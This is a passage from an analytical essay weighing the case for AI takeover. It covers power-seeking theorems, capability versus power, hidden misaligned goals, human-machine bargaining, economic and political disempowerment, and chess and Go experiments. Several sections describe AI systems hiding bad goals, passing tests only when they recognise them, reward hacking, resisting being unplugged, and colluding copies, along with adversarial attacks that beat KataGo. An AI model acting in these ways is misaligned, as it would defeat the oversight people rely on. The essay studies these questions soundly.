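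In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent that pursues power may not pursue very much of it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs machines that would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good argument that they would.

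The best-known formal attempt is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, a machine can either switch itself off or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and it gives each of these four outcomes a different value. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the outcomes. Switching off has the highest value in only six of them, so the machine does better by staying on in the other 18, or three quarters.

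Thorstad responds by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the best of the thirteen outcomes lies there in ten cases out of thirteen, so by the same reasoning most machines would enter it. If so, people have an easy way to make machines safe. But if a clever machine would treat Dreamland as another off switch, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

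Thorstad also doubts that machines will get their values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but a decently brought-up person helps her because of their upbringing, not by luck. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the right moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about a superhuman machine, because a system can state a moral objection without acting on it, and one with bad goals would have a reason to give the same answer.

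### How far the replies go

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as having a wider range of outcomes and probabilities to choose from, and proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose more power than less. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options by power.

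To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has one of two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
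|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three outcomes of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the worst outcome and the second wants a better chance of the best, so predicting which option an agent will take requires knowing something about its goals. But absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any alternative for both. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts little about machines with many rivals of similar strength, as people have, and more about machines with a good chance of near-absolute power. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry about.

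The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why so much depends on the machine's chances. He imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with even odds of getting away with it. Suppose that her ordinary life is worth 60 to her, a successful theft 100 and a failed one nothing, and that her dislike of lying and stealing costs her 10 either way. The theft is worth

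½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40

so she stays honest. If she were certain to succeed, it would be worth 90 and she would steal, although her values have not changed at all. In between, stealing pays once her chance of success is above 70 per cent.

Carlsmith argues that a machine able to take over the world very easily, by many routes, would have little reason to fear failure. It could probably also find a route that avoided whatever it most disliked doing. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough to make it try, whereas a weaker machine would need a much stronger motive.

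An employee who valued her ordinary life at 95 would still stay honest, so people could in principle make takeover unattractive by giving machines a good alternative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a machine might also want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Similarly, a state that cares even modestly about the people in rival states can seek power without obliterating those states, though their people might still end up under its rule.

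### Capability and power

If a decisive advantage matters so much, the next question is whether intelligence would provide one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that talk of superintelligence conflates capability with power. People are powerful mainly because of their tools, not their raw intelligence. A brilliant physicist alone on a desert island with no equipment has hardly more power than anyone else would.

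Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They have in mind methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions it needs. But *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this picture to superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. Their distinction between capability and power is a good reason to doubt that a very capable machine would automatically be powerful, but it is less help in assessing a machine that is already both.

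Capability can also be a way to gain power. Humans have better tools than chimpanzees because humans can invent them, and a machine that could design tools, earn money and hire people might not stay weak for long. Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so confining a machine to the internet may restrict it less than people think. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares a superhuman machine to a Go program that can give the best human player a two-stone start and still win. It suggests that such a machine might turn $1,000 into a fortune on the stock market in a month. But the stock market involves chance and hidden information, and Go does not.

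### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts, a research group, used pinball to show that there are things no intelligence could predict. In its simplified version, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and with gaps L of at least 5 cm between them. Nobody can aim the ball perfectly, so its actual path starts a tiny distance d from the intended one.

The paths hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart. With each bounce the error therefore grows by a factor of at least

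2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

If the ball starts within one atom's width of the intended position, the error grows like this:

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so if one path runs into the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Better equipment cannot remove this limit, because quantum mechanics makes a ball's speed less certain the more exactly its position is fixed. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could foresee about three bounces. A superintelligence with a million times that precision could foresee only eight or nine more.

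Some people are still much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that experts catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table.

A machine could do much the same by preferring plans that work however particular people react and adjusting them as it goes. It could gain a decisive advantage without knowing everything. A casino makes money every year without predicting a single spin of the roulette wheel, because the odds favour it. The machine's human opponents would face the same chaos, probably with worse forecasts.

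Chaos could still matter by making a takeover less certain to succeed. The employee needed a 70 per cent chance of success before stealing was worthwhile. If human politics is chaotic in the way pinball is, even a very capable machine might not be 70 per cent sure that any plan to take over would work.

### Goals that nobody can see

The case for a takeover has so far not relied on people being unable to understand the system. That inability is most relevant to the second premise, because people may then be unable to tell whether the system's goals conflict with theirs.

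Thorstad, who is sceptical about the rest of the argument, accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect. Even current AI systems are difficult to interpret, and one that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to reveal it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine weaker than its makers would have good reason to hide such a goal and behave well until it was strong enough to act.

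Punishing bad behaviour may make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers who penalise any power-seeking they see could end up rewarding systems that seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that people think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a machine has goals that conflict with theirs, and they put it through ten tests. A machine with good goals passes every time. If one with bad goals would fail each test half the time, its chance of passing all ten is 1/1,024. After ten passes, the probability that the machine has bad goals is

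(0.1 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000. But if a machine with bad goals can recognise a test and behave well whenever it is in one, it passes as reliably as a good machine does, and the probability is still 1 in 10 after ten tests or ten thousand.

People who could read the machine's goals directly would not have this problem, even if they did not understand everything else about it. An employer who cannot follow her accountant's spreadsheets can still suspect him of theft if she finds a one-way ticket to Brazil in his desk. So a mind could be far beyond human understanding in most respects without being dangerous for this reason, as long as people could reliably find out what it was trying to do.

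The 1 in 10 in the calculation had to come from outside the argument, such as from the convergence thesis or experience with earlier systems. When people cannot detect a machine's goals, they lose a way of finding out that they are safe, but this does not make a conflict more likely or give the machine any power.

### Clients and experts

People already depend on experts whose work they cannot follow and whose motives they cannot see. Economists study these relationships in principal-agent theory, where a principal relies on an agent to act for it, and the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Patients rely on surgeons in this way, shareholders on managers, and most drivers on mechanics. They protect themselves with incentives, audits, competition and the threat of dismissal, none of which requires them to understand the work.

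Incentives tie an agent's reward to a result that the client can judge. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofing can agree to pay a roofer only if the roof doesn't leak. But a clever agent may find a way to produce the measured result without the real one. Thorstad describes an AI agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. That trick is easy to spot, but a far more capable agent could find tricks that aren't. The client also needs something that the agent wants and cannot simply take.

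Audits work by making cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a mechanic gains £400 from an unnecessary repair if nobody notices, and loses £2,500 in future business if the driver finds out. If the driver gets a reliable second opinion one time in five, cheating brings the mechanic on average

0.8 × £400 − 0.2 × £2,500 = −£180

so it doesn't pay. Now suppose that he is so much more skilled than whoever gives the second opinion that it exposes only one in ten of the tricks it looks at. The driver's chance of finding out falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and cheating brings him £342. To deter him again, the driver would have to threaten a loss of more than £19,600, or check far more often.

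Rivals are a more reliable check on a very capable agent, because they can be just as capable. If three advisers each have a 1 in 10 chance of hiding a particular danger, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hide it is 1 in 1,000. If they collude, it may be 1 in 10 again. Human experts often find collusion hard to keep up, because each can gain by betraying the others. Copies of the same AI system might find it easier, since they could share the same goals and each could work out what the others would do without communicating. A client would do better to choose advisers that have different makers and training, and to reward any adviser that exposes another's deception.

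A client can dismiss an agent as a last resort, but only if the client notices that something is wrong and can manage without the agent. A company that has let one contractor build all its software may depend on him too much to fire him. Omohundro's chess robot would even try to stop its owner from unplugging it.

These methods usually depend on someone more powerful backing the client. A patient can sue a surgeon because the court can enforce its judgment and the surgeon cannot overrule it. A machine with a decisive advantage over everyone would have no such authority above it. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect bargains between people and machines to last only while neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

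The ordinary methods may still help a good deal with machines below that level. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he thinks people could combine the two approaches with machines as well. He accepts that a superintelligent agent might upset the balance of power these methods rely on. But he expects them to be especially useful with machines that are not yet fully superintelligent, which could then help people work out how to make their successors safe.

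## Whether people would still matter

The second half of step 4 is that people who do not control a superior intelligence become irrelevant. This could happen without anyone seizing power. It could happen in the economy, in politics or in science, and in one without the others. For example, a pensioner may produce nothing that anyone buys but still have the same vote as everyone else.

### A cook and a machine

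Many people fear that nobody will hire a human once machines do everything better. Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Under this principle, a person and a machine could both gain from trade even if the machine were better at both programming and cooking.

| Output in one hour | Programs | Meals |
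|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine is better at both cooking and writing programs. But when it spends an hour cooking ten meals, it gives up 100 programs, or ten programs for each meal. The person gives up only a fifth of a program for each meal. If the person cooks for two hours instead, there are still ten meals, and the machine has a free hour in which to write 100 more programs. The person could have written only two programs in those two hours, so both are better off if the machine gives the person between 2 and 100 programs in return.

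The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI outdid them at every task, because computing power will always be limited and its owners may have more valuable uses for it than jobs such as cooking.

The same table also shows why the cook's pay is limited. An hour of human cooking saves half an hour of machine time, and no employer will pay more for it than that half-hour costs. If machine time costs $40 an hour, the cook can earn up to $20. If the price falls to $1, she can earn at most 50 cents, even though she cooks as well as before. Comparative advantage still holds at that wage, because she would earn even less writing programs, but it doesn't ensure that she will earn enough to feed herself.

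*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers with horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Nothing in economics ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs will pay above any particular level.

In the past, automation usually created new work as it destroyed old work, and average wages rose. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could break this pattern. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks that nobody has invented yet, so it could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Smith is optimistic, but he allows that if people can turn energy into more computing power, it could be profitable to let humans starve and use the energy for machines.

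### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what would happen to an economy under two premises. The first is that computers can do every kind of work that people do, given some finite amount of computing power. This includes physical work, which computers would do through machinery, and even therapy, where he thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. The second is that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

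Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay constant while everything else grows. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, and hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

Restrepo proves that machines will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, though comparative advantage might seem to leave some kinds entirely to people. The reason is that the number of people is limited. If only people grew food and machines did everything else, the supply of everything else would keep growing while the supply of food stood still, and it would soon be profitable to use machines on farms too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the machines would cost.

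In the long run, the wage of anyone who does the same work as the machines is

wage = A × computing power needed to replace the worker

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds to the economy. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, A settles at a constant value. Wages then stop rising, while the economy goes on growing as fast as its computing power does.

The share of all income that goes to workers cannot exceed the share of all computing power that they represent. Restrepo uses estimates for the human brain of between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion people represent 8 × 10²⁵, which gives these limits once machines can do everything:

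| Operations a second by all machines | Largest possible share of income from work |
|---|---|
| 10²¹, Restrepo's figure for the present | 99.999% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% |
| 10⁵⁴, his upper figure for the long run | Practically nothing |

Workers can still earn a good income if their share of an enormous economy is tiny. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much in wages as before AGI. The proof uses an imaginary zone where people work without AGI. A typical group of workers could move there and produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive market, they would stay outside the zone only if they added at least as much to the economy by staying, and the market pays them what they add.

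Some workers can still lose badly. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, wages change smoothly as people move from one task to another. But if computing power is plentiful and the know-how is missing, people who can do something that machines can't may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as somebody works out how to automate their last task.

The floor also depends on labour and computing power being the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land and data centres bid for the same land, the workers may not be able to afford it. Restrepo accepts this, but argues that wages and rents together would still rise and that people own the land. This argument offers more reassurance to landowners than to their tenants, and it holds only if the machines or their owners respect property.

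Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would happen if people had to bargain for their share of resources. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people could live as well as before on a tenth of what they now use. An AI with no concern for people will leave them that tenth only if their help is worth more to it. If it could produce only 80 per cent of its full output without them, it does better to give up a tenth of the resources and produce 90 per cent with their help. If it could produce 95 per cent without them, it does better to keep everything.

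In this calculation, the outcome for people depends on how well the machine can manage without them, not on how capable it is. Once it can manage almost perfectly without them, people keep their old standard of living only if they can penalise it heavily or if it cares about them. Mohseni adds that if AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, those that care about people will survive only as long as somebody reliably penalises the others. If the machines are only tools, people have to bargain with the owners.

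Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". This economic irrelevance does not depend on whether people understand the AI. Understanding how the machine worked would not raise a cook's pay, which would depend on the price of machine time.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

People whose work nobody needs might still have a say in how they are governed. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people's inability to understand algorithms threatens that say more directly than the loss of their work does. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. A tax office that lets an algorithm choose whom to audit is already partly algocratic, even though no machine has seized power.

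People often complain that such systems collect their data in secret. Danaher is more concerned with opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the reasons behind a decision even when nobody is hiding anything. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
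3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks the threat remains even if the decisions are good, because good results are not enough to give a government the right to coerce people. He accepts that an algorithm may catch more tax evaders than an understaffed office can and may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

His example of opacity is an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is space, so a novel may sit beside a frying pan, and workers cannot find anything without a route from another algorithm. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of where everything is.

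Taxpayers can't leave the tax system the way workers can leave a job, so Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than what an algorithm is for. They must be able to examine and question the factors it uses, even if they don't understand every detail.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem, because the reviewers may not be able to follow the algorithm either. If a few experts can follow it, judges and citizens will have to take their word for it, and the result is epistocracy, rule by those who know best. People already defer to experts a great deal, but Danaher regards this as a compromise they should escape if they can. He also doubts that giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other algorithms would help. In early chess teams of people and computers, top players were sometimes a handicap because they kept overruling the computer. He fears that citizens with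 good assistants would likewise learn to just do as they were told.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that this is too simple, because opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. For example, if a benefits office's algorithm turns down a claim and the office can't say why, the claimant may have no way to contest the refusal, and that inability is what wrongs her. If this is right, a government could repair much of the damage without making the algorithm clearer, perhaps by letting human officials decide every appeal afresh.

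Legitimacy is also different from relevance. Voters who can vote out a government for using an opaque algorithm still matter, even if they understand very little of it, whereas a dictator's subjects may not matter at all, even if he explains every decree.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how voters could lose that power without anyone setting out to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought, and that AI could remove that need in one area after another.

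Companies would replace workers, and then managers, with AI that did the job better or more cheaply. A company that refused would lose business to its rivals. Machines would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and would keep them company, so culture would no longer depend on human artists or on what is good for human audiences. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI to run its offices would need less from its citizens. Each change would make the others easier. For instance, companies that got rich from AI could lobby for looser rules, and people who had grown up with AI companions might see no reason to object.

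Citizens could lose the leverage that a general strike gives them over the state. Suppose a strike halves everyone's wages for a month. If the state gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, it loses 30 per cent of that month's revenue and will probably want to negotiate. If it gets only 2 per cent from those taxes, it loses 1 per cent and can wait for the strike to end.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this story leaves out how societies behave. In the story, every change reinforces the next, and people drift towards disaster without seriously opposing it. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, and governments and companies have steered those technologies. Jedlička expects conflict to change the course of events or even reverse it, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, since people react to what they expect as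 well as to what has happened. For example, a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it will.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or predictable. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because people may lose the conflict. Their chances are best early on, while strikes still do damage, but that is also when they have the least reason to feel threatened.

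A different objection is that handing decisions to machines may not be a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and argues that AI that shared their aims could "increase our effective control of the situation". This makes sense if control means control over outcomes, as it does for Chin and colleagues. Someone who hires a good accountant usually has more control over her money, but she can also fire him, and people might not be able to dismiss a superhuman AI.

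### Whether the power to revoke is enough

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expresses little concern about disempowerment because people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people would keep their votes and formal authority but could still be disempowered. In its account, each time a government bypasses human judgment, its institutions get worse at exercising it, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the machines' decisions.

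Formal authority can outlast real power. The British monarch must still approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. Monarchs lost their power because they needed money that only Parliament could raise and because Parliament had armies, not because they failed to understand Parliament. The struggle included a civil war and the beheading of Charles I, which supports Jedlička's view that power rarely changes hands without conflict.

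Suppose a city lets an AI system run its waterworks, and the council can cancel the arrangement by a simple vote. If the last engineers who could run the works retired long ago, new ones need five years of training, and the reservoirs hold enough water for three weeks, the council cannot use its power to cancel. By the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the city is dependent but not yet permanently disempowered, because it could start training engineers now and cancel in five years.

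The council's position is much better if it can switch to a rival system. It would still depend on AI, but most people already depend on farmers and still control what they eat by choosing between shops. Choice preserves control only while the suppliers really compete. If every available system acted to keep people from running their own affairs, switching would not help.

The authority to set goals and revoke a delegation is therefore enough to keep people in control under the same conditions as the power to dismiss a contractor, provided that someone will also carry out the order. People need understanding mainly to notice when something is wrong, and often they need to understand only the results. Residents can see that their water is brown without knowing any chemistry. But they can't taste lead, so they need a test that doesn't rely on the system running the waterworks.

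### Interpreting the work of greater minds

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Enhanced people called metahumans have left ordinary researchers so far behind that no human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' work by studying translations of their findings, which lose much of the original, taking apart their devices to see how they work, and observing their laboratories from a distance.

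Chiang's humans are irrelevant only in science. They are safe and live amid abundance, and the fictional editor sees no sign that the metahumans are competing with them.

The human scientists in Chiang's story might have nothing to add even if they understood every metahuman paper. Chess players who could work out afterwards why Deep Blue's moves were good would still have struggled to find better ones. To contribute something new, Chiang's scientists would also need to be fast and inventive enough to discover it before the metahumans did.

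In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) thinks that human interpreters will matter more as machines produce more mathematics. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity that a country keeps only by training people for years. Human experts had to simplify one machine's argument before other mathematicians could build on it, so Park concludes that each new theorem from a machine makes the community of trained people more valuable.

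One of Park's examples is a small neural network that researchers trained to do arithmetic as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. When they examined its inner workings, they found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Nobody had taught it this method, and the researchers recognised it only because they already knew the mathematics.

Park also argues that checking proofs by computer requires human expertise rather than replacing it. In one attempt to translate a machine's result into a language that a computer could check, the software filled gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing, and someone had to know enough to notice. But this need may be temporary, since machines can also learn to write the missing mathematics and to look for placeholders.

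Even if mathematicians become more valuable, there may be nobody willing to pay for them. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and thinks such cuts stem partly from the belief that people need not be paid to do what machines can do. Everyone benefits from experts who can spot a subtle error in a powerful system, whichever university trains them, so each university has some reason to leave the training to others.

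Restrepo's model poses a more basic problem for Park, because simplifying proofs and finding hidden assumptions are also kinds of work. If machines learn to do them, the price of computing will limit a human interpreter's pay, just as it limits the cook's.

Human interpreters would be irreplaceable only where the aim is for people themselves to understand. A machine could explain to a jury why the evidence points to a defendant's guilt, but it could not understand the evidence for the jurors. Park's claim that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands is close to Danaher's first premise. Park's claim gives people a reason to keep training mathematicians even if machines become better at every part of mathematics, but it will persuade only those who already think that people should decide.

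### What a perfect teacher would change

Suppose anyone could learn in an afternoon what any superior machine was doing and why. The cook would earn no more. Chiang's scientists would learn a great deal but probably still discover nothing. A state that didn't need its citizens' taxes would have no new reason to listen to them, although they might notice sooner that they were losing influence, while they could still do something about it. Danaher's objection would lose most of its force, because people could question the decisions made about them, provided somebody had to answer.

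Failing to understand a machine seldom makes people irrelevant, though the two often occur together. Both can happen because the machine is more capable than they are, which leaves them unable to follow its work and gives others less reason to ask for theirs.

Roles that consist of judging, such as juror, inspector or voter, are an exception because they require understanding. An inspector who approves plans she can't follow contributes only a signature, and someone will eventually point out that the work would go faster without it. Her lack of understanding makes her irrelevant, and the decisions may lose their legitimacy for the same reason. Other roles require much less understanding. A shareholder who can't read a balance sheet can still sell her shares, and the company's directors will have to take notice if enough others do the same.

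## Experiments in which weaker players face or judge stronger ones

Even world champions can no longer predict or match the best chess and Go programs, so these games directly test step 3, the claim that people cannot control what they cannot predict. Someone who beats a program controls the outcome of the game but not the program itself. Games are a lenient test, however, because the program is superior only on the board, both sides can see the whole board, and nobody can change the rules mid-game.

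### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the weaker player can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
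| 800 | 1.0% |

At an Elo rating gap of 400 points, the weaker player gets about one point from every eleven games, and at 800, about one from every hundred. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal applied the Elo formula to an amateur rated about 1,100 playing Stockfish, a chess engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. The formula gives the amateur a chance of roughly 1 in 1.3 million, and the chance in practice is probably lower.

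### Starting with an extra piece

An amateur player, titotal, played the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. With Stockfish's queen gone, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops gone, the results were about even. With a rook gone, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

The winning method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, which a player can do without predicting Stockfish's next move. By the usual count, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Once both sides have exchanged their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent, and the engine has fewer pieces with which to set traps.

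But Stockfish is a poor test of what a stronger player can do from behind, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out in a reply that an engine trained to exploit human mistakes would easily beat a player of titotal's strength even without its queen.

Volunteers have built such engines from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they trained its neural network on games at knight odds, in which one side starts without a knight, against an engine that imitates strong human play. The training made Leela much stronger at these odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares the results of two grandmasters with almost identical ratings who played at knight odds, mostly in fast games. David Navara beat an ordinary Leela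 network 7 to 3 in March 2024, and Awonder Liang lost to the specially trained one 9.5 to 4.5 that December.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means giving up more material. *Search-contempt*, a 2025 paper on a search method for engines that play these games, found that the older odds engine improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. After that, it began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds games. An engine that starts behind therefore wins partly because it has a good model of how people go wrong.

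### How much a knight or an hour is worth

Few people can beat these engines in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the game. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela bots, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that players in the world's top 50 scored 4 per cent in 80 blitz games at knight odds. Hikaru Nakamura then lost at knight odds by 14 to 2. He expected an extra rook to help him much more, but he lost the rook-odds match too, by 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

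People do better with more time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue, played eight games against Leela at knight odds, with an hour plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to a report by Kaufman quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each and an extra rook. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five, even though it played at blitz speed and handled up to a dozen games at once.

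Leela's wins in Jerusalem mostly came from deep complications that a master can usually work out with enough time, but players lost because they couldn't work them out during the game. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent.

In another challenge in March 2026, Leela played without its queen and its human opponents played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster, played more than 400 games in which each player had three minutes per game plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong outscored Leela, 20 to 14.

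These results give a rough idea of how strong a human must be to score 50 per cent:

| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Rating needed for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes | About 2,600, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | 90 minutes | About 2,400, an international master |
| Rook | 3 minutes | About 2,900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes | About 2,600 |

If Leela at full strength is about as good as Stockfish, a grandmaster rated 2,600 would be about 950 points behind and could expect to score one point in about 240 games without a handicap. An extra knight raises that to one point in every two games, so the knight is worth about 950 rating points at this level. This estimate is approximate because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

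The same knight is worth less to a weaker player, because resources can offset intelligence only for someone who knows how to use them. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates the knight's worth at about 1,000 points for an international master, about 600 for a decent club player and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

Having more time to think also helps the weaker player a lot. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 points better against people playing blitz than against people with 90 minutes. Anyone who can make a cleverer opponent wait therefore gains a large advantage, which supports Vinge's view that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one.

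Avoiding a loss is easier than winning. An amateur in the discussion of Nakamura's match played 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds, losing nine and drawing five. In one of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns, then spent most of a hundred moves shuffling his king between two squares. Leela's settings helped him, because the odds bots generally accept a draw by repetition even when they are still far behind. A machine without that setting might have tried harder to break through.

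Titotal uses the chess results to argue that people might defeat a hostile superhuman AI if they caught it early, while they still had all the armies and power stations. The argument shows that a large enough advantage in resources can beat a large advantage in skill. But in chess, both players know that the game has begun and can count the pieces. One reader objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence. Titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. Nobody knows what advantage in such a conflict would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess.

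### Beating a superhuman Go program on level terms

Weaker players have also beaten superhuman programs without any handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Their first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until the result was safe, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

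They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it learned a better trick, which was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human player. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

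Most amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

He still could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but he only needed to predict that it would misjudge a ring of stones. This is a clear exception to step 3 and is consistent with Yampolskiy's proof, which rules out only perfect prediction.

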